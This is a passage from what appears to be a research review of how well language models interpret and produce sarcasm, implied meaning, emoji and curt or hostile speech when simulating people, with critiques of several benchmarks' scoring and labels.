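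Both conclusions are shaky. The 54% is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of the three students chose the same emotion, not a measure of accuracy. The students matched the final labels 61% of the time, but their own votes had helped decide those labels. Comparing the students in pairs is more useful. They disagreed in 608 of the 900 pairs of answers, so one student's answer matched another's only 32% of the time. A fourth student would probably match the final labels somewhat more often than that, since the labels usually reflect a majority. Even so, the gap between people and models looks much smaller than the one between 54% and 25%.

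A more basic problem with the labels is that "surprise" was the correct answer in 23% of scenarios, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten six of the seven models. This suggests that the score depends heavily on how a particular group tends to name emotions.

In one scenario, a programmer accidentally wipes out most of a day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great." All three students labelled the teammate's emotion as sadness. A model that answered "anger" would get no credit, even though it had understood that the teammate meant things had gone badly. In another scenario, a person whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again". The students chose sadness, surprise and joy, and an adjudicator settled on sadness. Anger seems at least as reasonable. Ten of the models' answers were "sarcasm",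 which isn't on the list of emotions, and the researchers converted these to "disgust".

The comparison between forms of speech is also weak because a different trio of students labelled each one, so the low score on sarcasm may partly reflect how those three people labelled it. Formatting also affected the scores, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. GPT-5-mini's answers were unreadable 28% of the time. A prompt that made it work through the scenario in steps eliminated the problem, and its score rose from 19% to 24%.

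CEI is therefore decent evidence that models can't predict which emotion these students would name, but poor evidence about whether models recognise sarcasm. Chun and colleagues have released every student's answers, so researchers could instead check whether a model's guesses are spread across emotions as the students' answers are.

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has better labels. It sorts the sarcastic lines in 690 short television dialogues into seven types, including deadpan, polite, self-deprecating and "brooding", which means frustration hidden behind politeness. Four people labelled each line, and a fifth, working independently, agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.67).

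Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the five models, 57%, when it reasoned step by step. Much of that came from getting 91% of the non-sarcastic lines right. It identified only 6% of the lines with brooding sarcasm and 10% of those with polite sarcasm, compared with 39% and 57% for the fifth annotator. Its most common error on every type of sarcasm was to miss it altogether, which is a clearer failure than the one in CEI.

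Gao and colleagues then had the models compare the emotion of the situation with the emotion of the remark, since a cheerful comment on a miserable event is often sarcastic. Claude's score on polite sarcasm rose to 33%, but its accuracy on sincere lines fell to 66% because it mistook more of them for sarcasm. All five models also took one character's playful "Like you, you big liar!" for sarcasm, although the speaker really was accusing a friend of lying.

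The annotators also struggled with brooding sarcasm, which shows how much a transcript leaves out. An actor can make "I'd love to" sound sincere or bitter through tone of voice alone. The test is fairer for a model that plays a texting partner, because people who text can't hear tone of voice either.

### Idioms, jokes and slang

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how loud, sentimental or sarcastic each one was. This method did not require a correct answer. Half of the sentences were plain, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in Gen Z slang. The other half were altered versions without the key feature. For example, "bite the bullet" became "eat the bullet".

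The researchers first averaged the ratings for each kind of sentence and checked whether a model's averages rose and fell with the students'. GPT-4 came closest, with an overall correlation of 0.76. They then tested whether models and students found the same sentences similar. They treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a point in space, measured the distance between every pair of points, and correlated the models' distances with the students'. GPT-4's correlation on this test was lower, at 0.64. Idioms and slang were the weakest areas, and humour was also weak. A typical slang item was "This food is gas", which means the food is excellent.

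Bollepally and colleagues interpret the second result as a difference in how people and models represent language. But they calculated the distances from ratings and didn't examine the models' internal workings, so the result could also reflect how models use a rating scale. Some questions, such as "is this relevant to you?", are also hard for a model to answer on the same basis as a student. A model may interpret "bite the bullet" correctly and still rate its loudness differently than students do.

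The slang result needs a comparison with older adults, whom the researchers didn't test. The students were 19 years old on average, so this was their own slang, and a fifty-year-old might match them no better than GPT-4 did. For someone building a character, slang is therefore as much a problem of age and group as of figurative language, because a model could sound right for one generation and wrong for another.

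The ranking changed with newer models. On the second measure, the correlation for slang rose from 0.43 with Gemma 3 27B to 0.69 with Gemma 4 31B, and the correlation for sarcasm rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Idioms and jokes stayed relatively weak. Emotional sentences had been among the easiest, but their correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the Gemma models. Because the results vary this much and there were only 20 intact sentences of each kind, it is risky to say which kind of figurative language models handle worst.

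### How much to read into a remark

Understanding a remark also means judging how much weight to give it. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) studied a small difference in wording. Jamie tells either an insurance agent or a friend who might buy a bicycle that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". In an earlier experiment with 371 people, precise speakers seemed more competent, better prepared and more pedantic. Precision made a bigger difference to how competent the speaker seemed when the listener was the insurance agent.

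GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same speakers. All three got the direction of every one of the ten human effects right, including the influence of the listener. They were much less reliable about the size of the effects. Mühlenbernd divided each model effect by the matching human effect, so that a ratio of 1 means a perfect match and 2 means that the model doubled it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\text{model effect}|}{|\text{human effect}|}$$

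These ratios differed from 1 by an average of 0.39 for GPT-4o mini and 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4. The average for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.48, mostly because it exaggerated. All three models would have received full marks on a test of only whether they judged precise speakers to be more competent.

Such exaggeration would mislead someone rehearsing an insurance claim with a model. If the model plays the agent and reacts two or three times as strongly as a person would to the word "about", the user will learn to worry too much about that word. The agent would still seem plausible, because its reaction differs from a person's only in strength.

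### Giving hints that people understand

A hint works only if the listener gets it, so a good way to test how well a model conveys implied meaning is to try its hints on people. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) does this with a party game called Wavelength. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a clue of a few words. The listener sees the scale and the clue and guesses the number. For a target of 70, where 100 is as cold as possible, one person's clue was "early winter". Listeners guessed 76 on average. The clue names only a time of year, so the listener has to consider why the speaker chose it over something colder or milder.

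The researchers recruited 708 people to give clues and guesses for 100 such problems. As listeners, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and the average guesses of the best model in each family generally correlated above 0.9 with human averages. However, the models' guesses varied less than people's. People disagree about how cold early winter is, for example, and a crowd of listeners simulated by one of these models would disagree too little.

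Models were weaker as speakers. When Qwen3 32B gave the clues, human listeners missed the target by 15.5 points on average, compared with 9.0 points for human clues. Telling the model to reason first reduced the error only to 14.2 points. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, people guessed 84 from the model's clue, "jeans", and 59 from the human clue, "Hollywood movie".

The researchers then applied Rational Speech Act theory, which treats speakers as choosing their words by predicting how a listener will take them. The model produced 32 possible clues for each target, and the same model, acting as a listener, estimated how likely each clue was to lead to the right number. The method chooses a clue with a probability proportional to the product of two terms:

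$$P(\text{clue} \mid \text{target}) \times P(\text{target} \mid \text{clue})$$

The first term is how likely the model was to offer the clue initially, and the second is how likely the listener is to recover the target from it. "Jeans" may score high on the first term as a clue for a fairly long thing, but it scores low on the second if listeners take it to mean something longer. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, this method reduced human listeners' error to 11.6 points.

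Human clues were still better, but the researchers had also selected these, collecting several for each problem and keeping the one that worked best on people. A typical person's first idea would presumably do worse than 9.0, so it is fairer to compare that figure with the 11.6 than with the 15.5.

The result also depended on the listener. With Qwen3 32B as the listener, the model's best method had an error of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for the human clues. With human listeners, the human clues did better. So a model can give hints that work better on a copy of itself than on people. When two instances of one model play Maya and Tom, their hints may work very well for this reason, and a judge built on the same model may also rate them highly.

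Wavelength players want to be understood as exactly as possible, but people in everyday life don't always want that. A model that has learned to choose the clearest clue might play Maya by asking directly for the lift, which would be less polite.

Gao and colleagues tested the production of sarcasm, in which the speaker's words and meaning pull apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100 sarcastic lines from a simple prompt, and a human rater judged that 52 were of the type requested. With a prompt that specified the emotion, the shock value and how far the words should clash with the situation, the number rose to 72. (The paper's abstract describes this relative gain of 38% as a preference among human evaluators, but nobody voted between the two sets.)

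When asked for "raging" sarcasm with the simple prompt, the model wrote a mild joke about staying up until 3 a.m. because sleep is overrated. With the detailed prompt, it wrote an office worker's rant about new rules that require staff to document their bathroom breaks. The second line is angrier, but it also has a much better target, because the model invented the absurd rules as well as the reaction to them. As with the yawn in the car, a model that writes both sides can set up its own remark. Tom would have to be sarcastic about whatever Maya had actually written. Brooding and manic sarcasm were the hardest types to produce, and the model's attempts at brooding sarcasm tended to become open reproach.

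Current models may also convey implied meaning poorly because their ordinary prose is unclear. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many frontier models use constructions that are grammatical but unusual in human writing and hard to follow. A possible reason is that training for coding and mathematics rewards right answers and does little to make models easy to understand. Unclear prose presumably obscures hints more than plain statements, since readers struggling with a sentence have less attention left for what it implies.

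### What prompting and training can change

Telling a model what a message implies improves its reply. In the second experiment in *Implicature in Interaction*, 84 people rated replies from five models on a scale from 1 to 5. Some replies came from an ordinary prompt, and others from a prompt that also described the kind of need behind the message. Replies from the prompt with this description scored higher for relevance and overall quality. The gains were modest, at about 0.25 to 0.4 points when the user wanted guidance or expressed a feeling, and smaller when the user wanted information.

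In the third experiment, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies and preferred the guided one 68% of the time. The researchers had drawn those pairs from cases with large rating gaps, so the figure doesn't show how often people would prefer guided replies in general. The prompt had also identified the implicature, which is the hard part of the task. The result shows that models can act on an implicature once somebody points it out, much as the small model tested on Saxena and colleagues' stories predicted behaviour better after a reminder of what the character believed. A designer can provide that help in a scripted exercise, where the hint is known in advance, but in an open conversation the model has to find the hint itself.

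Telling models to think harder has mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify sarcasm, made GPT-4o much worse on wordless replies, and barely changed the average score on CEI. More specific advice worked better in Mühlenbernd's study. Asking models to consider what the speaker might know and why they might have chosen those words reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average deviation from 1.48 to 0.85 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.54 to 0.31. But asking them to think about what else the speaker could have said made both models exaggerate more, probably because a model that has just compared "$500" with "about $500" treats the difference as important.

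Training can teach a model some of this reasoning. Sravanthi and colleagues trained three small models, each with one to two billion parameters, on indirect answers like John's. Adding a short explanation of why each answer meant yes or no raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points over training on the answers alone. The best of the three performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 35 times larger. But another language model generated many of the training examples, so it isn't clear how well the skill would carry over to people's messier replies.

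For that project, the researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to write arguments for the wrong interpretations. Most of the time it argued for the correct one instead, so a linguist had to write 50 templates for plausible misunderstandings. This suggests that a model may be worse at misunderstanding convincingly than at understanding. That matters for playing characters, because people often misread each other and a realistic Tom should occasionally miss a hint.

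### Why the results conflict

Models match people on some of these tests and barely beat chance on others, partly because the models themselves differ. Larger models did clearly better in *Implicature in Interaction* and the Wavelength study, and generally did better among the open models that Eo and Lim tested. Bollepally and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size, but their three Gemma models differed in generation as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

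A test is suspect when a tiny model scores as well as a far more capable one. On CEI, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Eo and Lim's spoken replies, a Phi model with under 4 billion parameters scored 100%, while GPT-4o scored 82%. The smaller model is unlikely to understand people better in either case. More likely, CEI depends on arbitrary labels, and Eo and Lim's test is so easy that the remaining errors come from something other than misunderstanding the implied meaning.

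The answer format also affects how well models score. A multiple-choice question includes the right interpretation, so the model only has to recognise it. In conversation, the model has to think of what Tom's silence could mean, then decide whether to mention the interpretation it favours, act on it quietly or let it pass. High multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate how well a model would cope as Maya. But the format can also make a model look worse than it is, as it may have done when models chose dull but true descriptions of silence.

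Most of these scores come from models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't establish the limits of systems in late 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the most recent frontier model among them, scored ten points below people on artificial implicatures and worse than chance on natural ones. Even if newer models have closed the gap on artificial implicatures, natural ones would still need testing, because people will use them when they talk to a simulated friend.

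## Can models read and choose emoji as people do?

Maya couldn't be sure what Tom meant by his upside-down face, and this kind of uncertainty is common. In *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"*, Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016) asked 304 people in the United States to rate popular emoji of faces and people from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). When two people rated the same image, they disagreed a quarter of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative. Of those who rated Microsoft's version of a smiling face with tightly closed eyes, 54% rated it positive and 44% negative.

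Phone makers also draw the same emoji differently. Participants described one grinning face as "blissfully happy" in Google's version and "ready to fight" in Apple's. But differences between the drawings mattered much less than differences between readers. On average, two people's ratings differed by 1.86 points when they saw the same image and by 2.03 points when they saw different companies' versions.

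These participants saw each emoji on its own. Miller, Kluver and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context*, tested whether people agree more when an emoji appears in a message. They ran the study with 2,482 people and ten of the most ambiguous emoji, shown either alone or in tweets. In general, the text didn't increase agreement. It made a pair of raised hands clearer and the "relieved face" less clear, and left most of the others about as ambiguous as they were alone. Some participants blamed sarcasm, and others wanted more context than a tweet provides.

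Friends have more context than strangers reading tweets, but emoji can still be ambiguous when someone writes to you directly. *Nobody Knows What Your Emojis Mean* (Brueck, 2016) reports that Hannah Miller, who led both studies, received a tweet about her research that ended with the ambiguous grin. She couldn't tell whether the sender liked the research.

### What would a correct answer be?

This disagreement makes it hard to write an answer key for a test of emoji reading. The key could be based on what the sender meant or on how most readers take the emoji, and these may differ. *Sentiment Perception of Readers and Writers in Emoji use* (2017) compared writers' happiness when they used an emoji in a comment with readers' ratings of the same emoji. For the crying face and the "disappointed but relieved" face, the writers' average was negative and the readers' was positive. The readers'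 ratings came from an earlier study, so the two groups were probably looking at different messages, and a writer's mood isn't quite the same as the tone of a comment. Still, a model that has learned how readers usually take an emoji could be wrong about the person who sent it.

Treating the majority's reading as the correct answer would favour a model that chooses that reading more consistently than people do, as GPT-4o did with implied meaning. If 85% of readers take an emoji as positive and 15% as negative, two random readers will disagree about a quarter of the time, as in the 2016 study. A model that always answers "positive" will match a random reader 85% of the time, but it would never warn Maya that Tom might take her message badly.

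Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's, or by writing messages with enough context to make one answer right.

### One sentence, two contexts

*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) took the second approach. Each of its 1,000 instances has an ambiguous sentence, a question about it, and two short contexts that lead to different answers. One sentence is "She posted a 💣 after the announcement." The emoji stands for shock if the context describes shocking news, and for an actual bomb if the context is a discussion of military action. The model sees one context at a time and answers in a word or phrase, with no options to choose from.

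Huang and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Query accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, counting each context separately. Pair accuracy is the share of sentences for which it gets both contexts right. If $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$ are 1 when the model is right about sentence $i$ in its first and second contexts, and 0 when it is wrong, then for $N$ sentences:

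$$\text{query accuracy} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_{i1}+c_{i2}) \qquad \text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{i1}\,c_{i2}$$

A model that ignores the context and always gives the emoji's dominant meaning would answer "shocking news" both times, so it would be right once and wrong once. If it did the same for every sentence, and the dominant meaning was always one of the two answers, it would score 50% on query accuracy and 0% on pair accuracy. Pair accuracy is the fairer score, since this model does no interpreting.

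Huang and colleagues tested nine models and a group of people. They sorted the sentences by the kind of context each one requires. One kind, "social intent", covers tone and attitude, such as whether an emoji is friendly or patronising, or whether a gesture accepts an offer sincerely or brushes it off. The table gives results for people and five of the models.

| | Query accuracy, all | Pair accuracy, all | Query accuracy, social intent | Pair accuracy, social intent |
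|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 88.5% | 90.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 58.8% | 72.3% | 54.2% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% | 66.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68.2% | 48.0% | 55.9% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5% | 36.7% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen-14B | 58.1% | 34.7% | 50.0% | 24.1% |

Social intent was the hardest category for every model in the table, but people found it no harder than the rest. Gemini 2.5 got 63.1% of pairs right when the answer depended on timing and events, but less than half that percentage when it depended on attitude. This is a problem for simulated conversation, because people often use emoji mainly to show attitude.

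Huang and colleagues take the gap between the two accuracies as a sign that models fail to change their answer when the context changes, but the gap alone doesn't show this. GPT-4's scores are roughly what unrelated mistakes would produce. If it had a 75.2% chance of getting each question right, independent of the other question in the pair, it would get both right 56.6% of the time, close to its actual 58.8%. The paper also reports that GPT-4 gave different answers in the two contexts only 41% of the time. That figure can't be right as described, because getting both questions right requires different answers, and GPT-4 got both right 58.8% of the time.

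A count of answers for three emoji is better evidence that models are biased towards particular readings. For a red lantern, 17 questions called for the literal meaning and 17 for a figurative one. GPT-4 gave the literal meaning 15 times, Gemini 2.5 gave it 14 times, and LLaMA-7B, a small model, gave it twice. The bias was towards figurative meanings, although people tend to expect machines to be too literal, and it was mild in the stronger models and severe in the weakest.

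Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *Emojis Decoded*. GPT-4 read the snakes in "Whole lotta snakes in my grass" as treacherous people, and the researchers marked this as an error because they thought the writer meant the animal. But "snake in the grass" is a common idiom for a treacherous person, so GPT-4 may well have been right.

EMODIS has fewer disputes of this kind because three reviewers checked every item, and the researchers rewrote or dropped any whose contexts didn't make the meanings clear. This is also why people could score 88.5% on it even though they disagree so much about ordinary tweets. A model could score perfectly on EMODIS and still be far too confident about Tom's upside-down face, because the test excludes messages that stay ambiguous in context.

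GPT-4 also judged whether each answer matched the key. This seems to have worked, since on a sample of items it agreed with human judges between 90.5% and 98.5% of the time, depending on whose answers it was marking. It marked its own answers very slightly more harshly than the humans did. Checking a short phrase against a key is much easier than judging whether a reply has the right tone, so the result is weak evidence of how well models would judge open conversation.

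The models' age is a bigger limitation. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, so the scores don't establish what the systems of December 2026 can do. The nearest test of newer models is *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), which doesn't test emoji. Models read a sentence involving two people and chose each one's emotion from five options. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 67.3 out of 100, about 26 points below human agreement. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, scored only a point lower. If reading emoji depends on the same skill, newer models may have improved at it less than their progress elsewhere would suggest, but someone would have to run EMODIS on them to find out.

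### Ironic emoji

Tom's upside-down face is a common way to mark irony, like the verbal sarcasm that models often miss. Zheng, Lyu and Luo (2025), in *Irony in Emojis*, compared GPT-4o's irony ratings for 82 emoji with how people used them on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Five students rated how ironic each post was from 1 to 5, and an emoji's human score was the average rating of the posts that contained it. GPT-4o rated how likely it would be to use each emoji to express irony. After rescaling, its ratings averaged 2.21 and the human scores averaged 1.73, and the two were weakly correlated (0.28).

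Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o sees more irony in emoji than people do, but their evidence is weak because the human and model scores measure different things. The human scores show how often an emoji's users are being ironic, while GPT-4o was asked which emoji to use for irony. Suppose a smirk appears in 1,000 posts, of which 100 are ironic, and most other emoji hardly ever appear in ironic posts. The smirk's human score would be low because 90% of its uses are sincere, but GPT-4o would be right to rate it highly because it is still the best emoji for expressing irony. The posts were also in Chinese, while GPT-4o learned mostly from English text.

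Zhou and colleagues' *Emojis Decoded* tests this more directly, although with an older model. GPT-4 judged whether 405 English tweets were ironic and was right 81.2% of the time, or 77.0% when the researchers deleted the emoji. Always answering "not ironic" would have scored 57%. One tweet read "work should be fun today" with an unhappy face added. GPT-4 called it ironic with the face and sincere without it, as most people would. So GPT-4 could notice an emoji that contradicts the words around it. This kind of irony is easy to detect because the contradiction is visible in the tweet, whereas Tom's emoji doesn't contradict anything he wrote.

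### Choosing an emoji

Understanding an upside-down face emoji is a different task from deciding to send one. A model playing Tom has to judge whether he would use an emoji at all, which one he would pick, and how Maya would take it.

In early tests, models supplied emoji for posts that people had already written. Lyu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. LMMs*, removed the emoji from 1,689 TikTok video descriptions and had GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could process images, suggest three for each. They then had the same model sum up each set of emoji, the original and the suggested, in one word and measured how far apart the two words were in meaning. The model's choices partly overlapped with people's, and the gap in meaning was similar across topics such as pets, music and family. The researchers didn't measure how much two people's choices would differ for the same video, so there is no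 way to tell whether the gap was large. The study is now mainly of historical interest.

*Emojis Decoded* used a stricter test, in which GPT-4 had to pick the emoji that a tweet's writer had actually used from a list of 20. GPT-4 was right 22% of the time, while a simple program trained on such tweets was right 43% of the time. The variation in people's choices evidently doesn't fully explain GPT-4's errors.

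The best recent evidence comes from *EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, September 2026), which had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each pick one of 136 emoji for every line in a large collection of conversations about emotional experiences. Three people then reviewed each of 1,297 choices in context, and the majority found 99.7% of the choices reasonable. This result is much better than NeuroBridge's, whose users were puzzled by emoji such as a crystal ball and an alien, though NeuroBridge's task was harder.

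A model's choice of emoji can be reasonable and still differ from a person's. Jin and colleagues also had three people choose emoji for 120 of the lines and measured how much their choices overlapped with the models'. For each emoji, they compared its share of the models' choices with its share of the people's and took the smaller number. They then added these numbers up, so that 1 means identical choices and 0 means nothing in common. The average overlap was 0.449. It rose to 0.670 when they grouped the emoji into nine families with similar uses, so some of the mismatch came from choosing different emoji that serve similar purposes.

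It is hard to tell whether an overlap of 0.449 is low, because the three people rarely agreed with one another. They never all chose the same emoji, and in two thirds of cases they chose three different ones. Any two of them matched only about 11% of the time. When the three people choose different emoji, the overlap is only a third even if all four models choose the same emoji as one of them. The models may therefore choose about as well as another person would, but this figure can't show that they do.

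The more important limitation is that the models were labelling lines that people had written. They had to pick an emoji every time, although many real messages have none, and they had no information about the speakers beyond the conversation and its background. A model could do very well at this task and still make Tom sound unlike himself by putting an emoji in every message, even if each choice was reasonable.

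### Suiting the emoji to the person

As of late 2026, there is still little evidence on whether models choose emoji that suit a particular character. Most of it concerns broad groups, and much of it is old.

Culture can change an emoji's meaning. In China, people often use the plain smiling face ironically. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026) asked 29 people which WeChat emoji were safe to send. Thirteen advised against the plain smile unless the sender was very sure of the intention, which tied it with the waving "bye" as the riskiest. Almost all considered the facepalm safe. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the plain smile could make a Chinese character who is meant to be friendly sound cold.

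*Emojis Decoded* reports that GPT-4 described the smile emoji as friendly when simply asked to explain it, but gave its ironic meaning when the researchers mentioned Chinese pop culture. In a simulation, the designer would have to mention the culture, and a designer who doesn't know that the smile is risky has no reason to. Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-4V also often misread Japanese symbols. They compared it with Americans, who were unsure about these symbols too, so the comparison is little help in predicting how a Japanese reader would judge the model.

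Naming a group can bring out a stereotype instead, as it did when researchers added the word "autistic" to a character's description. When Zhou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for emoji associated with French users, its list included a croissant, but real French users stand out for their fondness for hearts. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a woman or as a man while choosing emoji for tweets, about a fifth of its choices differed between the two roles, but its accuracy was 21% in both. The researchers gave every tweet to both roles, whoever had written it, so the test couldn't show whether acting as a woman or a man made the model's choices more like those of real women or men.

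Age had a more plausible effect. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a social media user of a certain age, its rated willingness to use emoji ironically fell as the age rose from under 20 to over 65. This fits earlier findings that younger adults are better at detecting irony in emoji. But the study had no ratings from people of different ages for comparison, so GPT-4o may have got the direction of the effect right and its size wrong, as models did when judging speakers who said "about $500". A sixty-year-old character who never used emoji ironically, for example, would exaggerate a real tendency.

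In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of such caricature when models imitate individuals. They had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families play 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US presidential election, replying to the same posts those users had replied to. When given a user's profile and some past posts, the models matched the user's politics more consistently, but they also used more emoji, partisan hashtags and emotional phrasing than the real person. Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration". A model given a handful of posts containing three flag emoji may treat flags as typical of the user and add one to every reply.

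Political arguments on a public site are very different from two friends texting, and these models are now at least a generation old. But designers also usually teach a model someone's style with examples of past messages, so a designer who puts an upside-down face in one of Tom's sample replies should check how often the model repeats it.

Researchers have paid the least attention to how relationships affect emoji choice. Tom might send the upside-down face to Maya, a heart to his sister and no emoji to his manager. A good test would give a model one person's earlier messages to several people, with everyone's permission, and have it write the next message to each. Researchers could then check whether the model used emoji as often as the person did with each recipient, and ask the recipients which messages sounded wrong.

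## Can a model be blunt, impatient or hostile when the role calls for it?

Suppose Tom is in a worse mood when Maya asks for a lift. If he is blunt, he writes, "No. Working." If he is impatient, he answers her second message with "Said seven already" and then stops replying. If he is hostile, he tells her to get a taxi and stop treating him like a taxi driver. If he is malicious, he might write, "Of course! Wait outside, I'll be there at six", and then leave her waiting in the rain.

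A blunt speaker leaves out the usual softening, often with no ill will. Impatience is a reaction to how a conversation is going, so it has to appear at the right moments. Hostility is open aggression, while malice is a wish to do harm, which often works best behind a friendly manner. A model may manage one of these and miss another. In the published tests, models produce open hostility fairly readily, but they tend to be too polite to play an ordinary curt customer and too obvious to play a schemer. NeuroBridge's character had some trouble being blunt, since several users found its supposedly curt messages perfectly reasonable.

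### Curt customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison with people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop and a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer instead, in tasks such as booking a flight or returning an air purifier. They compared the results with those of 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same GPT-5.2 agent throughout.

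The figures for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, show how much a simulated customer can differ from a real one. The last column is a similarity score out of 100.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a polite expression such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
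| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The similarity score is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If $M$ is the model's figure and $H$ is the human figure, then:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

For politeness, this gives

$$\frac{2\times 15.3}{49.0+15.3}\times 100 \approx 47.6$$

Identical figures score 100. The score doesn't show the direction of an error, so a simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its messages would score about the same as GPT-4o. It also compares only overall rates, so it doesn't measure whether the polite messages come at the right moments.

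A human and GPT-4o each played the same customer, who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", then said it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the human took eight. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, but GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and suggested another booking to start with.

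Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four use the Dice formula to compare communication style, how customers give out information, how they ask for and express certainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Another score compares the customers' ratings of the agent. The last is 100 × (1 − ECE), where ECE, or expected calibration error, measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. To calculate it, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate:

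$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,p_{\text{sim}}(b)-p_{\text{human}}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks at level $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and each $p$ is a success rate.

Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7 on the index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall but only 45.1 on communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 overall, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

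### How angry were the real customers?

The human data don't suggest that simulated customers need to be angrier. On a sample of 50 tasks, only 1.3% of people's messages contained words of emotion or frustration, the same share as for GPT-5-mini. People mostly showed impatience by writing less and repeating themselves.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate people more realistically by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, against 6% for people, and those expressing emotion fell to 0.7%. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The prompt may have failed partly because it described a feeling, frustration, when the simulator's main shortcoming was that it rarely sent two-word replies. This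 was a single prompt tested on a small sample, so a better one might have worked.

The people were also acting, and none of them had really lost a suitcase, so real customers may be ruder. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) drew on records of real users and found that their language was more direct and emotionally charged than the simulators', especially about failed deliveries and poor service. The simulators hedged more and took more care to save the other party's face.

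Other tests agree about politeness but less so about length. On the same benchmark's shopping tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's. But the two groups wrote about the same number of words per message, so simulated customers don't have to be long-winded. *TRACER* (2026) analysed why simulated customers seemed non-human and found that giving too much information at once was a problem in 78% to 87% of cases for Gemini and Doubao models. Their messages also had too few typos and unfinished sentences.

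In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users asking an AI assistant for help with code or writing. They had a model describe each user's behaviour, grouped similar descriptions, and measured how often real and simulated users fell into each group. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users among the general-purpose models, but on coding their distance from real users was about 0.25, compared with 0.03 between two sets of real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced people's habit of rejecting a proposed solution but not their terse, commanding messages, and it added greetings, farewells and thanks that real users seldom wrote.

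Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on this test and poorly on the User-Sim Index, so a simulator's ranking depends a good deal on the task and the measure. A model that plays an impatient programmer convincingly may not play an impatient customer well.

### Newer models argue more than people do

The newest results make it hard to describe simulated users as simply too agreeable. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) identified points in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Huang then had several models write the user's next message and compared how often the real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had said.

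| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
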